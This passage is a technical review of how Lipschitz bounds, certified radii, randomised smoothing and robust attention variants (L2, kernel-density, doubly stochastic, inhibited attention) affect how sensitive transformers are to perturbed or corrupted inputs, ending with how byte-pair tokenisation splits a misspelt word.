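for all inputs $x$ and $y$. The smallest such $K$ is its Lipschitz constant. Researchers can now train transformers that have a bound of this kind. So far, though, the language models with a small bound predict text much worse than ordinary ones, and those that predict well have bounds too large to guarantee anything.

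### From a bound to a guarantee

To get a guarantee for a classifier, one needs both $K$ and the margin $m(x)$, which is the lead of the top label's logit over the next highest. If the input moves by a Euclidean distance of $\varepsilon$ (the square root of the summed squared changes), the logits together move by at most $K\varepsilon$. The label changes only if another logit catches up with the top one. The shortest way for that to happen is for the top logit to fall by $m/2$ and the other to rise by $m/2$, which moves the logits by a Euclidean distance of $m/\sqrt2$. The label therefore cannot change as long as

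$$\varepsilon<\frac{m(x)}{\sqrt2\,K}.$$

This distance is the certified radius. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) proves the general version for the $p$-norm, where the factor $\sqrt2$ becomes $2^{1-1/p}$. The factor is 2 when distance is the largest change to any single number.

With logits of 5 and 2 and $K=2$, the certified Euclidean radius is 1.06. Whether that is large depends on the norm used to measure the change. A 224×224 colour photograph consists of 150,528 numbers between 0 and 1. Raising each number by 1/255 changes the image by a Euclidean distance of 1.52, which is outside the radius, even though each number changes by less than 0.004.

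A small $K$ is not very informative unless we also know the margin. Dividing all the logits by 100 divides both $K$ and the margin by 100, so the radius doesn't change.

### How bounds combine across layers

For multiplication by a matrix, the smallest Euclidean bound is the matrix's largest singular value, the greatest factor by which it stretches any vector. When one function follows another, their bounds multiply. When a network adds two functions, their bounds add. A residual connection computes $x+g(x)$, and the plain copy of $x$ has a bound of 1, so

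$$\mathrm{Lip}(x+g(x))\le 1+\mathrm{Lip}(g).$$

Even if every attention and feed-forward step has a sensitivity bound of 1, each residual connection doubles the bound for the whole network. A 24-layer transformer has 48 residual connections, so its overall bound is $2^{48}$, or about 280 trillion.

The product of the per-step bounds can be exact, for instance if every step returns its input unchanged, but it is usually too high. For example, one matrix might double the first number in a vector and halve the second, and the next might do the opposite. Each has a bound of 2, so the product is 4, but together they leave the vector unchanged, so the true Lipschitz constant is 1. Computing the exact constant is NP-hard even for simpler networks, which makes it impractical for large ones.

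### Why ordinary attention has no bound

*The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2021) proved that dot-product attention has no finite Lipschitz constant if its inputs can be arbitrarily large. For example, suppose three tokens are the numbers 0, 10 and −10, and each logit is the product of two tokens. The token 0 has a logit of 0 with every token, so it attends to all three equally and its output is their average, 0. Changing it to 0.01 changes its logits with 10 and −10 to 0.1 and −0.1. It then attends more to 10, and its output rises to about 0.67, which is 67 times the change in the input. If the other tokens are 100 and −100, the factor for very small changes is about 6,700. The factor grows with the variance of the other tokens, which has no upper limit.

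Real transformers normalise vectors before attention, which limits how large the inputs to attention can be. But the usual normalisation divides by the spread of the numbers in a vector, so a spread of 0.001 magnifies small differences a thousandfold. Implementations add a small constant to avoid dividing by zero, which makes the bound on sensitivity finite but still very large.

### Early designs with a bound

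Kim and colleagues replaced the dot product with a distance. In their L2 attention, the logit between tokens $i$ and $j$ is

$$-\frac{\|x_iW^Q-x_jW^K\|^2}{\sqrt{d_k}},\qquad W^Q=W^K.$$

In the example with 0, 10 and −10, the distant tokens now have logits of −100 and almost no weight, so a small change to the first token barely affects its output. In general, tokens far enough away to cause a large change in the output get too little weight to do so. The bound can fail unless the query and key matrices are the same. For inputs of $n$ tokens, the Euclidean bound grows like $\sqrt n\log n$, but it doesn't depend on how large the token values are.

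*LipsFormer* (2023) changed more of the transformer, mainly to make training stable. Its normalisation, CenterNorm, subtracts a vector's mean but does not divide by the spread. Its attention scores are cosines, as in threshold differential attention, and it also rescales the values to length 1. Its residual connections compute $x+\alpha g(x)$, with $\alpha$ starting between 0.1 and 0.2, and its weight matrices start with a largest singular value of 1. It did well at classifying ImageNet pictures, but according to Luo and colleagues, the proven bound on its attention grows with the square of the number of tokens, faster than for L2 attention. The weights can also grow during training, so the bound is known only once training ends.

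### What newer designs can represent

A bound excludes some functions, and a particular design might exclude many more than it has to. Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb (2026), in *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers*, prove that this need not happen. Their attention layer updates a query $x$, given context tokens $y_1,\dots,y_n$, by

$$x\;\mapsto\;x-\eta\sum_j \alpha_j\,Ay_j,\qquad \alpha=\mathrm{softmax}\big(\langle x,Ay_1\rangle,\dots,\langle x,Ay_n\rangle\big).$$

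The bound depends on using the same matrix $A$ for the logits and the values, and on subtracting the average where ordinary attention adds it. The derivative of the weighted average with respect to $x$ is the covariance matrix of the vectors $Ay_j$, whose eigenvalues lie between 0 and $M=\max_j\|Ay_j\|^2$. The derivative of the whole layer therefore has eigenvalues between $1-\eta M$ and 1. If $\eta$ is at most $2/M$, these lie between −1 and 1, and the layer never moves two queries further apart, however many context tokens there are. Adding the average would have allowed eigenvalues of up to $1+\eta M$. The feed-forward layer, $x-\tau W^\top\max(0,Wx+b)$, has a bound of 1 for the same reason if $\tau$ is small enough.

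The theorem covers functions that output one number and whose sensitivity is at most 1 to the query and at most some fixed $C$ to the context. On any closed and bounded set of inputs, transformers of this design that obey the same two bounds can approximate every such function as closely as desired. The proof builds the function from maxima and minima of simpler ones, which works because the maximum or minimum of two functions that obey the bounds also obeys them. Vectors have no natural maximum, so the proof does not extend to a model that outputs a list of logits.

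The theorem does not establish how large the network must be or whether training would find it. The permitted step size $\eta$ also depends on the size of the largest vectors that can reach each layer, which Furuya and colleagues concede is hard to estimate. To handle length, they treat the context as a distribution of tokens, which makes "a b" and "a a b b" the same context, so the model cannot count tokens unless the embeddings also carry positions. They mention another 2026 design, by anonymous researchers, that also has attention with a bound of 1 but uses a different kind of update.

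### The price in a language model

Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, provide the best evidence on what a bound costs in practice. They removed all normalisation from a language model of 145 million parameters, divided the attention logits by $d_k$ instead of $\sqrt{d_k}$, and replaced each residual connection with a weighted average,

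$$\frac{N-1}{N}\,x+\frac1N\,g(x),$$

where $N$ is the number of layers. If $g$ has a bound of 1, so does the average, and depth no longer matters.

They also limited the largest singular value of each weight matrix after every training step. Spectral normalisation, which some methods for estimating uncertainty also use, scales down the whole matrix to meet the limit. Their own method, spectral soft cap, mostly shrinks the singular values that are too large. With a limit of 2, normalisation turns singular values of 4, 1 and 0.5 into 2, 0.5 and 0.25, while an ideal cap only reduces the 4 to 2, which preserves more of what the matrix has learned.

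How well such limits work depends on the optimiser, the rule that turns error signals into weight changes. With the Muon optimiser, no update has a singular value above the learning rate $\eta$, so the largest singular value $w$ of a weight matrix grows by at most $\eta$ per step. Ordinary weight decay, which multiplies the matrix by $1-\lambda\eta$ at each step, then strictly limits $w$ to $1/\lambda$, the value at which growth and decay balance and $w=w(1-\lambda\eta)+\eta$. AdamW, the usual optimiser, has no such limit on its updates. In 2,400 training runs on small image classifiers and small transformers, Muon consistently reached lower error and lower Lipschitz bounds than AdamW.

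The table shows results for the larger model on internet text. Accuracy is the share of next tokens that the model predicts correctly, and the activations come from one batch of 393,000 tokens.

| Model | Lipschitz bound | Accuracy | Largest activation | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary baseline | None | 39.4% | 148,480 | 0.7 billion |
| LipsFormer design | $10^{130}$ | 30.1% | 61 | 0.7 billion |
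| Weight limit of 1 | 10 | 21.2% | 14 | 0.7 billion |
| Weight limit of 8, soft cap | $10^{110}$ | 36.5% | 292 | 0.7 billion |
| Weight limit of 16 | $10^{264}$ | 39.5% | 160 | 2.8 billion |

A bound of 10 reduces accuracy by almost half. Matching the baseline requires a bound of $10^{264}$ and four times as much training data. With that bound and a margin of 10, the certified radius is around $10^{-263}$. The guarantee is then of no practical use, because a 32-bit number close to 1 cannot represent a change much smaller than $10^{-7}$.

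The bound grows so large because the weighted average only helps while $g$ has a bound near 1. For example, a feed-forward step with two matrices at the limit of 16 has a bound of about 227. With $N=24$, each such step multiplies the total bound by 10.4 after averaging, and 24 of them multiply it by more than $10^{24}$. Attention increases the total further, since its bound also depends on how large the activations could become.

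Even with the bound of 10, a small input change can move a single logit substantially. Newhouse and colleagues measure changes by their root mean square at the token position where it is largest. In a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, a change concentrated in one logit can be 224 times its root mean square. So if every embedding changes by a root mean square of 0.001, the bound limits the root mean square change in the logits to 0.01, but one logit could still move by 2.2, which is often enough to change the predicted token.

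The largest activation in the $10^{264}$ model was 160, about a thousandth of the baseline's, which suggests that the model operates very far from its worst case on ordinary text. The constrained models also trained stably without normalisation, while the same design without weight limits failed to train. Low activations may make it easier to run a model with low-precision numbers, but they do not measure sensitivity, and a model with small activations could still react sharply to a changed word. These activations were also measured on ordinary text, not on unexpected inputs.

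The team did test sensitivity directly, but in a much simpler network, a feed-forward classifier of small pictures from CIFAR-10. One version had a sensitivity bound of 15.2 and the other 7,618.8, and both were about 45% accurate on unaltered pictures. When an attacker altered 2,000 test pictures, the version with the lower bound lost accuracy more slowly as the permitted change grew. Its confidence in the right answer started lower but also declined more gradually. The two versions used different optimisers as well as different weight limits, so the bound may not explain the whole difference. The network has no attention, so the result is a reason to run the same test on a language model but is not evidence of how one would perform.

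Results were more encouraging in a smaller language experiment, where a three-layer transformer trained on Shakespeare had a sensitivity bound below 2 and a lower prediction error than a published baseline (1.29 compared with 1.47). Newhouse and colleagues caution that the baseline may not have been well tuned. The experiment still suggests that how much a bound worsens performance depends heavily on the task's difficulty and the network's depth.

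### The conflict with sharp attention

To resist dispersion, a head must be able to give one token a much higher logit than the rest. Veličković and colleagues' result that this requires large weights or large inputs sets a floor under the Lipschitz bound. Let the input vectors have length at most $R$, and let $A=K^\top Q/\sqrt{d_k}$ combine the query matrix $Q$ and key matrix $K$. The logits then lie between $-\|A\|R^2$ and $\|A\|R^2$, so a spread of $\delta$ requires $\|A\|R^2\ge\delta/2$. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2024), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, prove that one masked head with value matrix $V$ has a Lipschitz constant of at most

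$$\sqrt3\,\|V\|\,\sqrt{\|A\|^2R^4(n+1)+n}.$$

For one token among 4,000 to get half the attention weight when the others have equal scores, its score must be about 8.3 higher than theirs. That requires $\|A\|R^2$ to be at least 4.15, so the formula gives at least $467\,\|V\|$. The formula gives $110\,\|V\|$ for a head that ignores content and spreads its attention evenly.

Conversely, a tight bound limits how strongly attention can focus on one token. If queries and keys have a root mean square of at most 1 and the model divides their dot product by $d_k$, every logit lies between −1 and 1. Among 1,000 tokens, the best match can then get at most 0.7% of the weight. The model can multiply the logits by a larger number to focus more strongly, but this raises the bound. Weak focus may partly explain why the model with a bound of 10 predicted so poorly. Cosine attention has the same limitation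 because its logits can differ by at most twice the multiplier.

However, the conflict concerns the worst case, and sharp attention can be less sensitive than soft attention on many inputs. If a head chooses between two tokens with equal logits, raising one logit by 0.1 raises that token's weight from 50% to 52.5%, or to 73% if the head first multiplies its logits by ten. But if one token starts with a lead of 1 and loses 0.1 of it, its weight falls from 73% to 71% without the multiplication and only from 99.995% to 99.988% with it. Sharpening makes a head more sensitive near a tie and less sensitive elsewhere. Castin and colleagues prove a similar result for very large inputs, where the sensitivity of attention stops growing with the size of the inputs except in rare configurations such as exact ties.

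An engineer who wants predictable behaviour would therefore want to know how often unfamiliar inputs bring an attention head close to a tie. A global bound does not measure this, because it is the same whether ties are common or very rare.

### Sensitivity on real text

One can also measure sensitivity at a particular input by finding the small change that moves the output most. Castin and colleagues did this for attention layers in two older language models, BERT and GPT-2, using passages of 2 to 100 tokens from *Alice in Wonderland* and news articles. Sensitivity grew roughly with the fourth root of passage length, so the layers were about twice as sensitive on a passage 16 times as long. On inputs constructed to produce high sensitivity, it grew with the square root of length, as in the worst-case formula, so the same increase in length would make the layers four times as sensitive.

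The pretrained GPT-2 was an exception. Even on real text, its sensitivity could grow faster than the square root of the length, apparently because the vectors entering attention were larger in longer passages. This does not contradict the theorem, which assumes a fixed maximum vector size. All of these measurements are for single attention layers, so they don't show how sensitivity combines across a whole model.

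A measured average is usually much closer to what users will experience than a worst-case bound is. But it is not a guarantee, and it describes only the kind of text it was measured on, which is a serious limitation for unexpected inputs.

### Certifying one input at a time

Formal verification checks whether any change within a given distance of one particular input can alter the label, which avoids overestimating sensitivity as a global bound does. One exact method describes the trained network as a set of equations and inequalities and searches for a counterexample. In networks that use $\max(0,x)$, each unit is either on or off for a given input, so 50 units that could be either within that distance leave up to $2^{50}$ combinations to rule out. Luo and colleagues report that exact methods only work for small networks.

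Faster methods calculate a range for each internal value and pass the ranges from layer to layer. These methods never certify a label wrongly, but they may fail to certify a safe input because the ranges widen with depth. Attention makes the ranges widen quickly because it multiplies uncertain queries by uncertain keys and then exponentiates the result. Luo and colleagues still list certifying large architectures such as transformers among the open challenges.

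Randomised smoothing scales better because it treats the network as a black box. A program adds random Gaussian noise to the input many times, runs the network on each copy, and returns the most common label. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the top label has a probability of at least $p>1/2$, the returned label cannot change within a Euclidean radius of

$$\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

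where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With $\sigma=0.5$ and $p=0.99$, the radius is 1.16.

The network can be of any size, but each answer takes many runs. Being 99.9% sure that $p$ is at least 0.99 would take 688 noisy runs that all agree. The guarantee applies to the majority vote, not to a single run, and the network must already be able to recognise noisy inputs. Smoothing is software around a model, so it is an alternative to changing the architecture. For a large language model, hundreds of runs per answer would require a lot of computation.

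### Small changes to a text

Text lacks the natural small changes that images have, where any pixel can become slightly brighter. The distance between two embeddings can be measured, but no user can type a word whose embedding lies a thousandth of the way from "cat" to "dog". Replacing one token with another usually moves its embedding much further than any certified radius for a large model would allow. A typing error may also split a word into more tokens and shift everything after it, and the usual norms cannot measure the distance between inputs of different lengths.

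Edit distance is a more natural measure for text. It counts the characters that one must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into another. Luo and colleagues describe LipsLev, a 2024 method by Rocamora and others for convolutional networks, not transformers. It trains text classifiers with a bound of 1 in this distance. If each edit can reduce the margin by at most 1, a margin of 3.5 protects the label against any three edits.

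Edit distance is a poor measure of difference in meaning. "The drug is now safe" and "The drug is not safe" differ by one letter, and a useful classifier should treat them differently. "The medicine no longer poses any danger" is many edits away from the first sentence but means nearly the same. A small bound on how much the output can change per edit would make a model resistant to typing errors, but it would equally limit the model's response to a single letter that reverses the meaning. Any single number $K$ has this problem because it limits harmful and necessary sensitivity alike.

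### Inputs far from the training data

Most unexpected inputs are not small changes to familiar ones. A light fog might raise every value in the 224×224 photograph by 0.2, which is a Euclidean distance of about 78, compared with the certified radius of 1.06 in the earlier example. The bound of $K=2$ still applies to the foggy picture, but it only limits the change in the logits to 155, and a change of a few units is enough to change the label.

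A guarantee can also hold around the unfamiliar input itself, but it only ensures that nearby inputs get the same label. A cat-breed classifier may label an X-ray "Siamese" with a large margin and a large certified radius. Every copy of the X-ray altered within that radius then gets the same wrong label.

Repeated words also show that low sensitivity doesn't ensure good behaviour in language models. Castin and colleagues note that when a sequence is one vector repeated any number of times, an attention layer with an identity value matrix has a local sensitivity of exactly 1, far below the worst case for a long input. Yet long runs of one word made Llama 2 treat later tokens as the start of a text and drift into unrelated output.

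## Can attention discount corrupted words and image patches?

Mud on a camera lens may spoil one area of a photograph and leave the rest clear. A transformer could cope by giving the damaged patches little attention. Researchers have designed several kinds of attention for this purpose, and small models that use them often score a few points higher on damaged inputs. But many of the tests use fog, blur or noise that affects every patch, so they reveal little about whether attention can find the clean patches in a partly damaged picture.

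### How one bad patch moves the average

Attention outputs a weighted average, so one extreme value can change the output a lot. Suppose a head attends to four patches, and each patch's value vector is a single number. Three clean patches have a logit of 1 and a value of 1. The fourth was the same until noise changed its logit to 2 and its value to 9. Softmax now gives it $e^2/(3e+e^2)$, or 48%, of the weight, and the output rises from 1 to 4.8. The noise increased both the patch's value and the attention it gets.

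Averaging can also protect a model. If every patch has independent noise and a head attends equally to 196 of them, the noise in the average is a fourteenth as large. Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding The Robustness in Vision Transformers*, added random noise to a transformer's input and found that the disturbance shrank through the middle layers, while the patches' vectors formed fewer groups. Attention is therefore most vulnerable when the damage itself raises a patch's attention weight. Guo (2023), in *Improving Robustness of Vision Transformers by Reducing Sensitivity To Patch*, suspected that attention easily becomes too sensitive to individual patches, and noted that two designs built for robustness still lost more than 15% accuracy on corrupted pictures.

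### Treating the bad patch as an outlier

Statisticians have long had ways to protect averages from outliers, and Han, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *Designing Robust Transformers using Robust Kernel Density Estimation*, applied them to attention. If all keys have the same length, softmax attention weights each value by how close its key is to the query, on a bell-shaped (Gaussian) curve. Their method multiplies each of these weights by a second number, $\omega_j$, which is smaller for unusual keys. In a slightly simplified form, the output is

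$$\hat h=\frac{\sum_j \omega_j\,e^{z_j}\,v_j}{\sum_j \omega_j\,e^{z_j}},$$

where $z_j$ is the logit and $v_j$ the value of token $j$. The full method calculates $\omega_j$ separately for the top and bottom of the fraction.

To find $\omega_j$, the method centres a Gaussian curve on every key, averages the curves, and measures the distance $d_j$ from each key's own curve to the average. One option, the Huber loss, makes $\omega_j$ proportional to 1 up to some distance $a$ and to $a/d_j$ beyond it. Suppose the three clean keys in the example coincide and the corrupted key is far from them. The distances are then 0.35 for the clean keys and 1.06 for the corrupted one. With $a=0.35$, the corrupted patch's $\omega$ is a third of the others'. Its share of the attention falls from 48% to 23%, and the output falls from 4.8 to 2.9. Repeatedly recalculating the distances with the new weights lowers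 the output only to 2.6. Han and colleagues stop after one update to save time.

This method detects unusual patches, which are not necessarily damaged. If three patches show sky and the fourth shows a bird, it reduces the weight on the bird. If the same kind of damage affects three of the four patches, the method reduces the weight on the clean one because it is now the outlier.

A variant that needs less compute draws several random subsets of the tokens, calculates how well each subset matches the query on average, and attends only to the subset with the median score.

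Han and colleagues tested both approaches on language as well as images. They trained 16-layer models on 256-token windows of Wikipedia articles, then replaced selected keywords in the test text with "AAA". The table shows perplexity, where lower is better.

| Attention | Ordinary text | Keywords replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 34.3 | 74.6 |
| Outliers down-weighted, Huber loss | 32.3 | 55.7 |
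| Outliers down-weighted, weights from an optimisation program | 32.2 | 55.0 |
| Median subset | 34.7 | 52.1 |

The improvement is large, and this tests discounting directly because the bad tokens are surrounded by good ones. However, the replacement was always the same string, which is easier to recognise as odd than varied, realistic errors. It is also unclear why the median works so well. Each subset was 80% as long as the text, so more than half of the subsets should contain any particular bad word, and the median subset would usually contain it too.

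The gains on images were smaller. In a model with 5.7 million parameters, the optimised weights raised accuracy from 72.2% to 73.2% on ordinary ImageNet pictures and from 52.6% to 56.0% on pictures altered by a simple attack. The corruption score on ImageNet-C, where lower is better, improved from 71.1 to 68.3. The median version was slightly less accurate than softmax on ordinary pictures and on sketches. Some of the baseline figures look doubtful, because the ordinary model supposedly got 37% of sketches right but only 3% of the restyled pictures in ImageNet-R.

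None of the variants adds parameters, but they differ in speed. The median version ran almost as fast as ordinary attention. The version with optimised weights has to solve a separate optimisation problem in every layer, which takes so much computation that Han and colleagues left it out of their speed comparison.

### Turning down features instead of patches

Fog lowers the contrast of every patch, so there may be no outlier to find. A network might still benefit from relying less on the features that fog disturbs. Zhou and colleagues designed fully attentional networks, which apply attention across channels as well as patches. A channel is one position in the patches' vectors, so a model with vectors of 384 numbers has 384 channels.

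Their first version compares every channel with every other across the whole image. Channels with similar patterns reinforce each other, and isolated ones lose influence. This takes a lot of computation when there are many channels, and softmax leaves most of them with very little weight. The more efficient version compares each channel only with the average of all channels and multiplies it by a number between 0 and 1, so a strong channel doesn't reduce the weight of the others.

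An ordinary transformer scored 79.9% on clean ImageNet pictures and 58.1% on the corrupted pictures in ImageNet-C. The first version raised these scores to 81.3% and 61.7%, and the efficient one to 82.5% and 64.6%. Part of the gain on corrupted pictures comes from the model being better at classifying pictures in general. If corruptions such as fog and noise reduced the log-odds of a correct answer by the same amount in both models, a model with 82.5% clean accuracy would score about 62.2% on ImageNet-C. That leaves about 2.4 points of the efficient version's 6.5-point gain as effective robustness. The new network also had about 28 million parameters, compared with 22 million for the ordinary one.

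### Limiting how much attention a patch can receive

Softmax fixes the total attention each token gives, but not the total it receives. If all four patches in the earlier example assign a logit of 2 to the corrupted patch and 1 to each of the others, the corrupted patch receives 0.48 from each patch, or 1.9 in total. Doubly stochastic attention also requires the attention each token receives to sum to one. Sinkhorn's algorithm achieves this by alternately rescaling the rows and columns of the attention matrix until every row and column sums to close to one.

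In the example, every weight becomes 0.25, and the output is 3.0 instead of 4.8. The limit also applies to useful patches, so four patches cannot all concentrate on the one that shows the bird. It also rules out attention sinks. But a single patch can still put all its attention on the corrupted one, as long as the others put none there.

*Your Attention Matters* (Tamayo-Rousseau, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared this method with four others in seven-layer image transformers. Sigmoid attention calculates each weight separately, so raising one token's weight doesn't lower the others. Linear attention replaces the exponential with a function that makes computation grow in proportion to the number of tokens instead of its square. Cosine attention uses the angle between query and key and divides by a learned power of the number of tokens.

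They trained each model from scratch on three sets of pictures. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 have 10 and 100 classes of 32×32-pixel pictures, and Imagenette has 10 ImageNet classes at 224×224 pixels. They compared the five methods only on fog, because the methods hardly differed in early trials with Gaussian noise. The table shows accuracy in percent and, in brackets, the percentage of the model's fog-free accuracy that remains. The relative drop is 100 minus the bracketed figure.

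| Pictures | Fog in | Softmax | Sigmoid | Linear | Doubly stochastic | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Neither | 88.6 | 87.3 | 89.1 | 88.0 | 88.9 |
| | Training | 81.0 (91.4) | 74.5 (85.3) | 1.0 (1.1) | 81.0 (92.0) | 79.0 (88.9) |
| | Test | 67.0 (75.6) | 61.5 (70.4) | 68.0 (76.3) | 67.2 (76.4) | 64.0 (72.0) |
| | Both | 81.5 (92.0) | 76.5 (87.6) | 1.0 (1.1) | 84.0 (95.5) | 81.9 (92.1) |
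| CIFAR-100 | Neither | 65.0 | 57.5 | 55.0 | 59.2 | 62.0 |
| | Training | 49.0 (75.4) | 38.5 (67.0) | 1.0 (1.8) | 46.0 (77.7) | 48.0 (77.4) |
| | Test | 33.5 (51.5) | 24.0 (41.7) | 21.5 (39.1) | 29.0 (49.0) | 32.0 (51.6) |
| | Both | 52.0 (80.0) | 40.0 (69.6) | 1.0 (1.8) | 48.5 (81.9) | 48.4 (78.1) |
| Imagenette | Neither | 77.0 | 68.0 | 76.0 | 75.3 | 75.2 |
| | Training | 70.0 (90.9) | 60.5 (89.0) | 67.5 (88.8) | 68.5 (91.0) | 66.0 (87.8) |
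| | Test | 63.0 (81.8) | 49.0 (72.1) | 58.0 (76.3) | 63.5 (84.3) | 56.0 (74.5) |
| | Both | 73.0 (94.8) | 63.0 (92.6) | 73.0 (96.1) | 75.2 (99.9) | 69.0 (91.8) |

Tamayo-Rousseau and colleagues conclude that doubly stochastic attention is the most robust. It keeps the largest share of its fog-free accuracy in eight of the nine foggy settings. But it is the most accurate in only three of them and ties with softmax in another, while softmax is the most accurate in four.

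Fog is an unexpected input only when it is absent from training, and in that setting the best type of attention depends heavily on the measure. On CIFAR-100, softmax is the most accurate in fog, at 33.5%, but cosine attention keeps the largest share of its clear-image accuracy, by a tenth of a point. Doubly stochastic attention loses fewer points than softmax (30.2 compared with 31.5), but it keeps a smaller share and is 4.5 points less accurate. On CIFAR-10, linear attention is the most accurate and doubly stochastic attention keeps the largest share, again by a tenth of a point. Leads of a tenth of a point mean little, because each result comes from one training run, and chance alone gives a standard error of about half a point on CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images.

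Doubly stochastic attention does best by both measures on Imagenette, but the models there had different sizes. The researchers tuned each method's settings separately, and on Imagenette the doubly stochastic model used vectors of 768 numbers and a wide feed-forward network. The softmax model used vectors of 384 numbers and a narrow feed-forward network, so its layers had about an eighth as many weights. Size can't fully explain this result, because sigmoid attention also had the larger layers and came last.

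Linear attention's fall to 1% is also strange, because a model that always gives the same answer would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The measurement may be wrong. Tamayo-Rousseau and colleagues attribute the result to unstable training and advise against using linear attention with noisy data, but on Imagenette, linear attention trained without trouble on foggy images.

The comparison doesn't break down compute by method. A typical training run took about 10 hours, and the whole project took about 80 GPU-days, mostly for tuning. The Sinkhorn algorithm adds up to 20 rounds of rescaling to each attention step on CIFAR-10, and up to 6 on the other two datasets.

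Training data affected accuracy on foggy pictures much more than the choice of attention did. Adding fog to the training pictures raised the softmax model's accuracy on foggy test pictures by 14.5 points on CIFAR-10, 18.5 on CIFAR-100 and 10 on Imagenette. Switching from softmax to doubly stochastic attention without foggy training data changed that accuracy by +0.2, −4.5 and +0.5 points, respectively.

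### Subtracting attention from poor matches

Softmax gives some weight even to patches that match the query badly. Van der Wal, Strisciuglio and Azzopardi (2026), in *Inhibited Self-Attention*, remove it by calculating a second set of weights from the logits with their signs reversed, which are largest for the worst matches. They subtract these from the ordinary weights, replace negative results with a tiny positive number, and rescale:

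$$\tilde\alpha_j=\max\big(\mathrm{softmax}(z)_j-a\,\mathrm{softmax}(-z)_j,\;10^{-10}\big).$$

The strength $a$ starts at 1 and changes during training.

Inhibition helps if the corrupted patch is a poor match. With logits of 2 for the clean patches and 1 for the corrupted one, softmax still gives the corrupted patch 11% of the weight, and the output is 1.9. Inhibited attention with $a=1$ gives it almost no weight, and the output is 1. But with the original logits of 1 for the clean patches and 2 for the corrupted one, inhibition removes the three clean patches, and the output rises to 9. Relying on too few tokens is a known weakness of attention in image transformers, and *Robustifying Token Attention* (Guo, Stutz and Schiele, 2023) calls it overfocusing.

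Van der Wal and colleagues trained small transformers on ImageNet, three times each. Inhibition raised the share of the strongest attention that fell on the object in the picture by over 25 percentage points. As with register tokens, accuracy changed far less, rising from 78.9% to 79.0% on ordinary pictures and from 39.4% to 40.4% on ImageNet-R. An adaptation of an earlier method, which subtracts attention weights computed from a second set of queries and keys, did not improve on the 39.4% on ImageNet-R.

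The test most like a single corrupted patch adds a watermark of Chinese characters to each picture. The ordinary model lost 10.0 points and the inhibited one lost 9.3, but this difference is about as large as the variation between runs, so inhibition gave no clear protection. On photographs of birds with swapped backgrounds, inhibition raised accuracy for the hardest group, waterbirds on land, from 81.6% to 83.8%. In a second transformer, DeiT, accuracy for that group rose by a similar amount but fell slightly for two others, so the average did not improve.

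Van der Wal and colleagues also report the best relative corruption error on ImageNet-C. That score adjusts for each model's clean accuracy and averages over all the corruptions, so it can be good even if inhibition does nothing on some of them.

### Training later layers with structured noise

Adding noise inside a network during training can make its later layers less sensitive to certain changes in the input. Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, passed clean and altered versions of the same pictures through a trained network and recorded how one early layer's output changed. They then added random noise with the same pattern of variation to that layer, so if blur usually raises two of the layer's output values together, the noise does too. With this noise present, they retrained the later layers on clean pictures.

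Most of their experiments used a small convolutional network and 28×28-pixel pictures of clothing. The table shows accuracy at fairly strong levels of damage, averaged over ten runs. Unstructured noise is equally strong but changes each number independently.

| Damage | No noise | Unstructured noise | Structured noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion blur | 30% | 29% | 64% |
| Black square over part of the picture | 46% | 44% | 78% |
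| Rotation | 28% | 30% | 63% |
| Snow | 50% | 49% | 79% |
| Change of perspective | 61% | 61% | 72% |
| Elastic distortion | 79% | 79% | 77% |

Structured noise did not help with elastic distortion, but it beat unstructured noise by a wide margin in all the other rows. However, the noise in these tests was modelled on the same kind of damage as the test images contained. Noise based on one kind of natural damage usually gave little or no protection against another, apart from a few similar pairs such as snow and changes in brightness. The method therefore needs examples of the damage in advance, which makes it closer to data augmentation than to a built-in defence against unexpected inputs. Patterns taken from one adversarial attack carried over to others, but ordinary adversarial training still worked better, with 74% accuracy under one attack compared with 57%. Stronger noise also reduced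 accuracy on clean pictures.

Preble and colleagues tested only one transformer, a small one fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, and only against the same type of attack. At the best noise strength, structured noise again worked better than unstructured noise. They did not test the transformer on blur, snow or covered areas. The method averages the changes over all patches, so it gives later layers no information about which patch is damaged.

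### Larger models and language

None of these experiments used a vision-language model, which reads pictures and text together and typically has billions of parameters. The largest network that Zhou and colleagues built had about 80 million, and the others were mostly much smaller. The arithmetic of the four-patch example applies at any size, but the measured gains may not. A large model has usually trained on far more varied pictures, including foggy ones, and the fog results suggest this training could matter more than the type of attention. A 32×32 picture has about a fiftieth as many pixels as a 224×224 one, so results on such small pictures are a poor guide to how a model handles a small damaged area in a detailed scene. The ImageNet results are better evidence, but they only cover choosing one label for a picture.

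Han and colleagues tested robust kernel density attention on language, but their models were small by current standards. Sander and colleagues introduced doubly stochastic attention in 2022 and tested it on language tasks including sentiment analysis and machine translation. Some of these methods would need changes to work in a text generator, where a mask stops each token from attending to later ones. In doubly stochastic attention, the mask would force the first token to give itself a weight of 1. That is all the attention a token can receive, so the second token could attend only to itself, and so on through the text. No token would receive information from another. Channel attention compares features across the whole input, including later words that a text generator must not use.

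Inhibited attention could work with a mask if the subtraction ignored later tokens. Threshold differential attention also subtracts one set of weights from another. Huang and colleagues tested it in a language model, but on long texts rather than corrupted ones. Even a method that reliably discounts corrupted tokens would only partly help with typing errors, because they can change how the tokeniser splits a word before attention begins.

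## Does changing how text is encoded make models less fragile?

The tokeniser splits a misspelt word into tokens before the language model processes it. Most tokenisers use byte-pair encoding, which starts from single bytes (an unaccented letter is one byte) and learns a list of merges by repeatedly joining the most frequent adjacent pair in a sample of text. To split a new word, the tokeniser applies the merges in the order it learned them.

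Suppose the list includes, in this order, o+n, b+r, o+w, w+on, ow+n and br+own. The word "brown" then becomes br-o-w-n, br-ow-n, br-own and finally a single token. In the misspelling "brwon", the "o" and "n" are adjacent, so they merge first, and the model ends up receiving "br", a meaningless fragment, and "won", an unrelated word.

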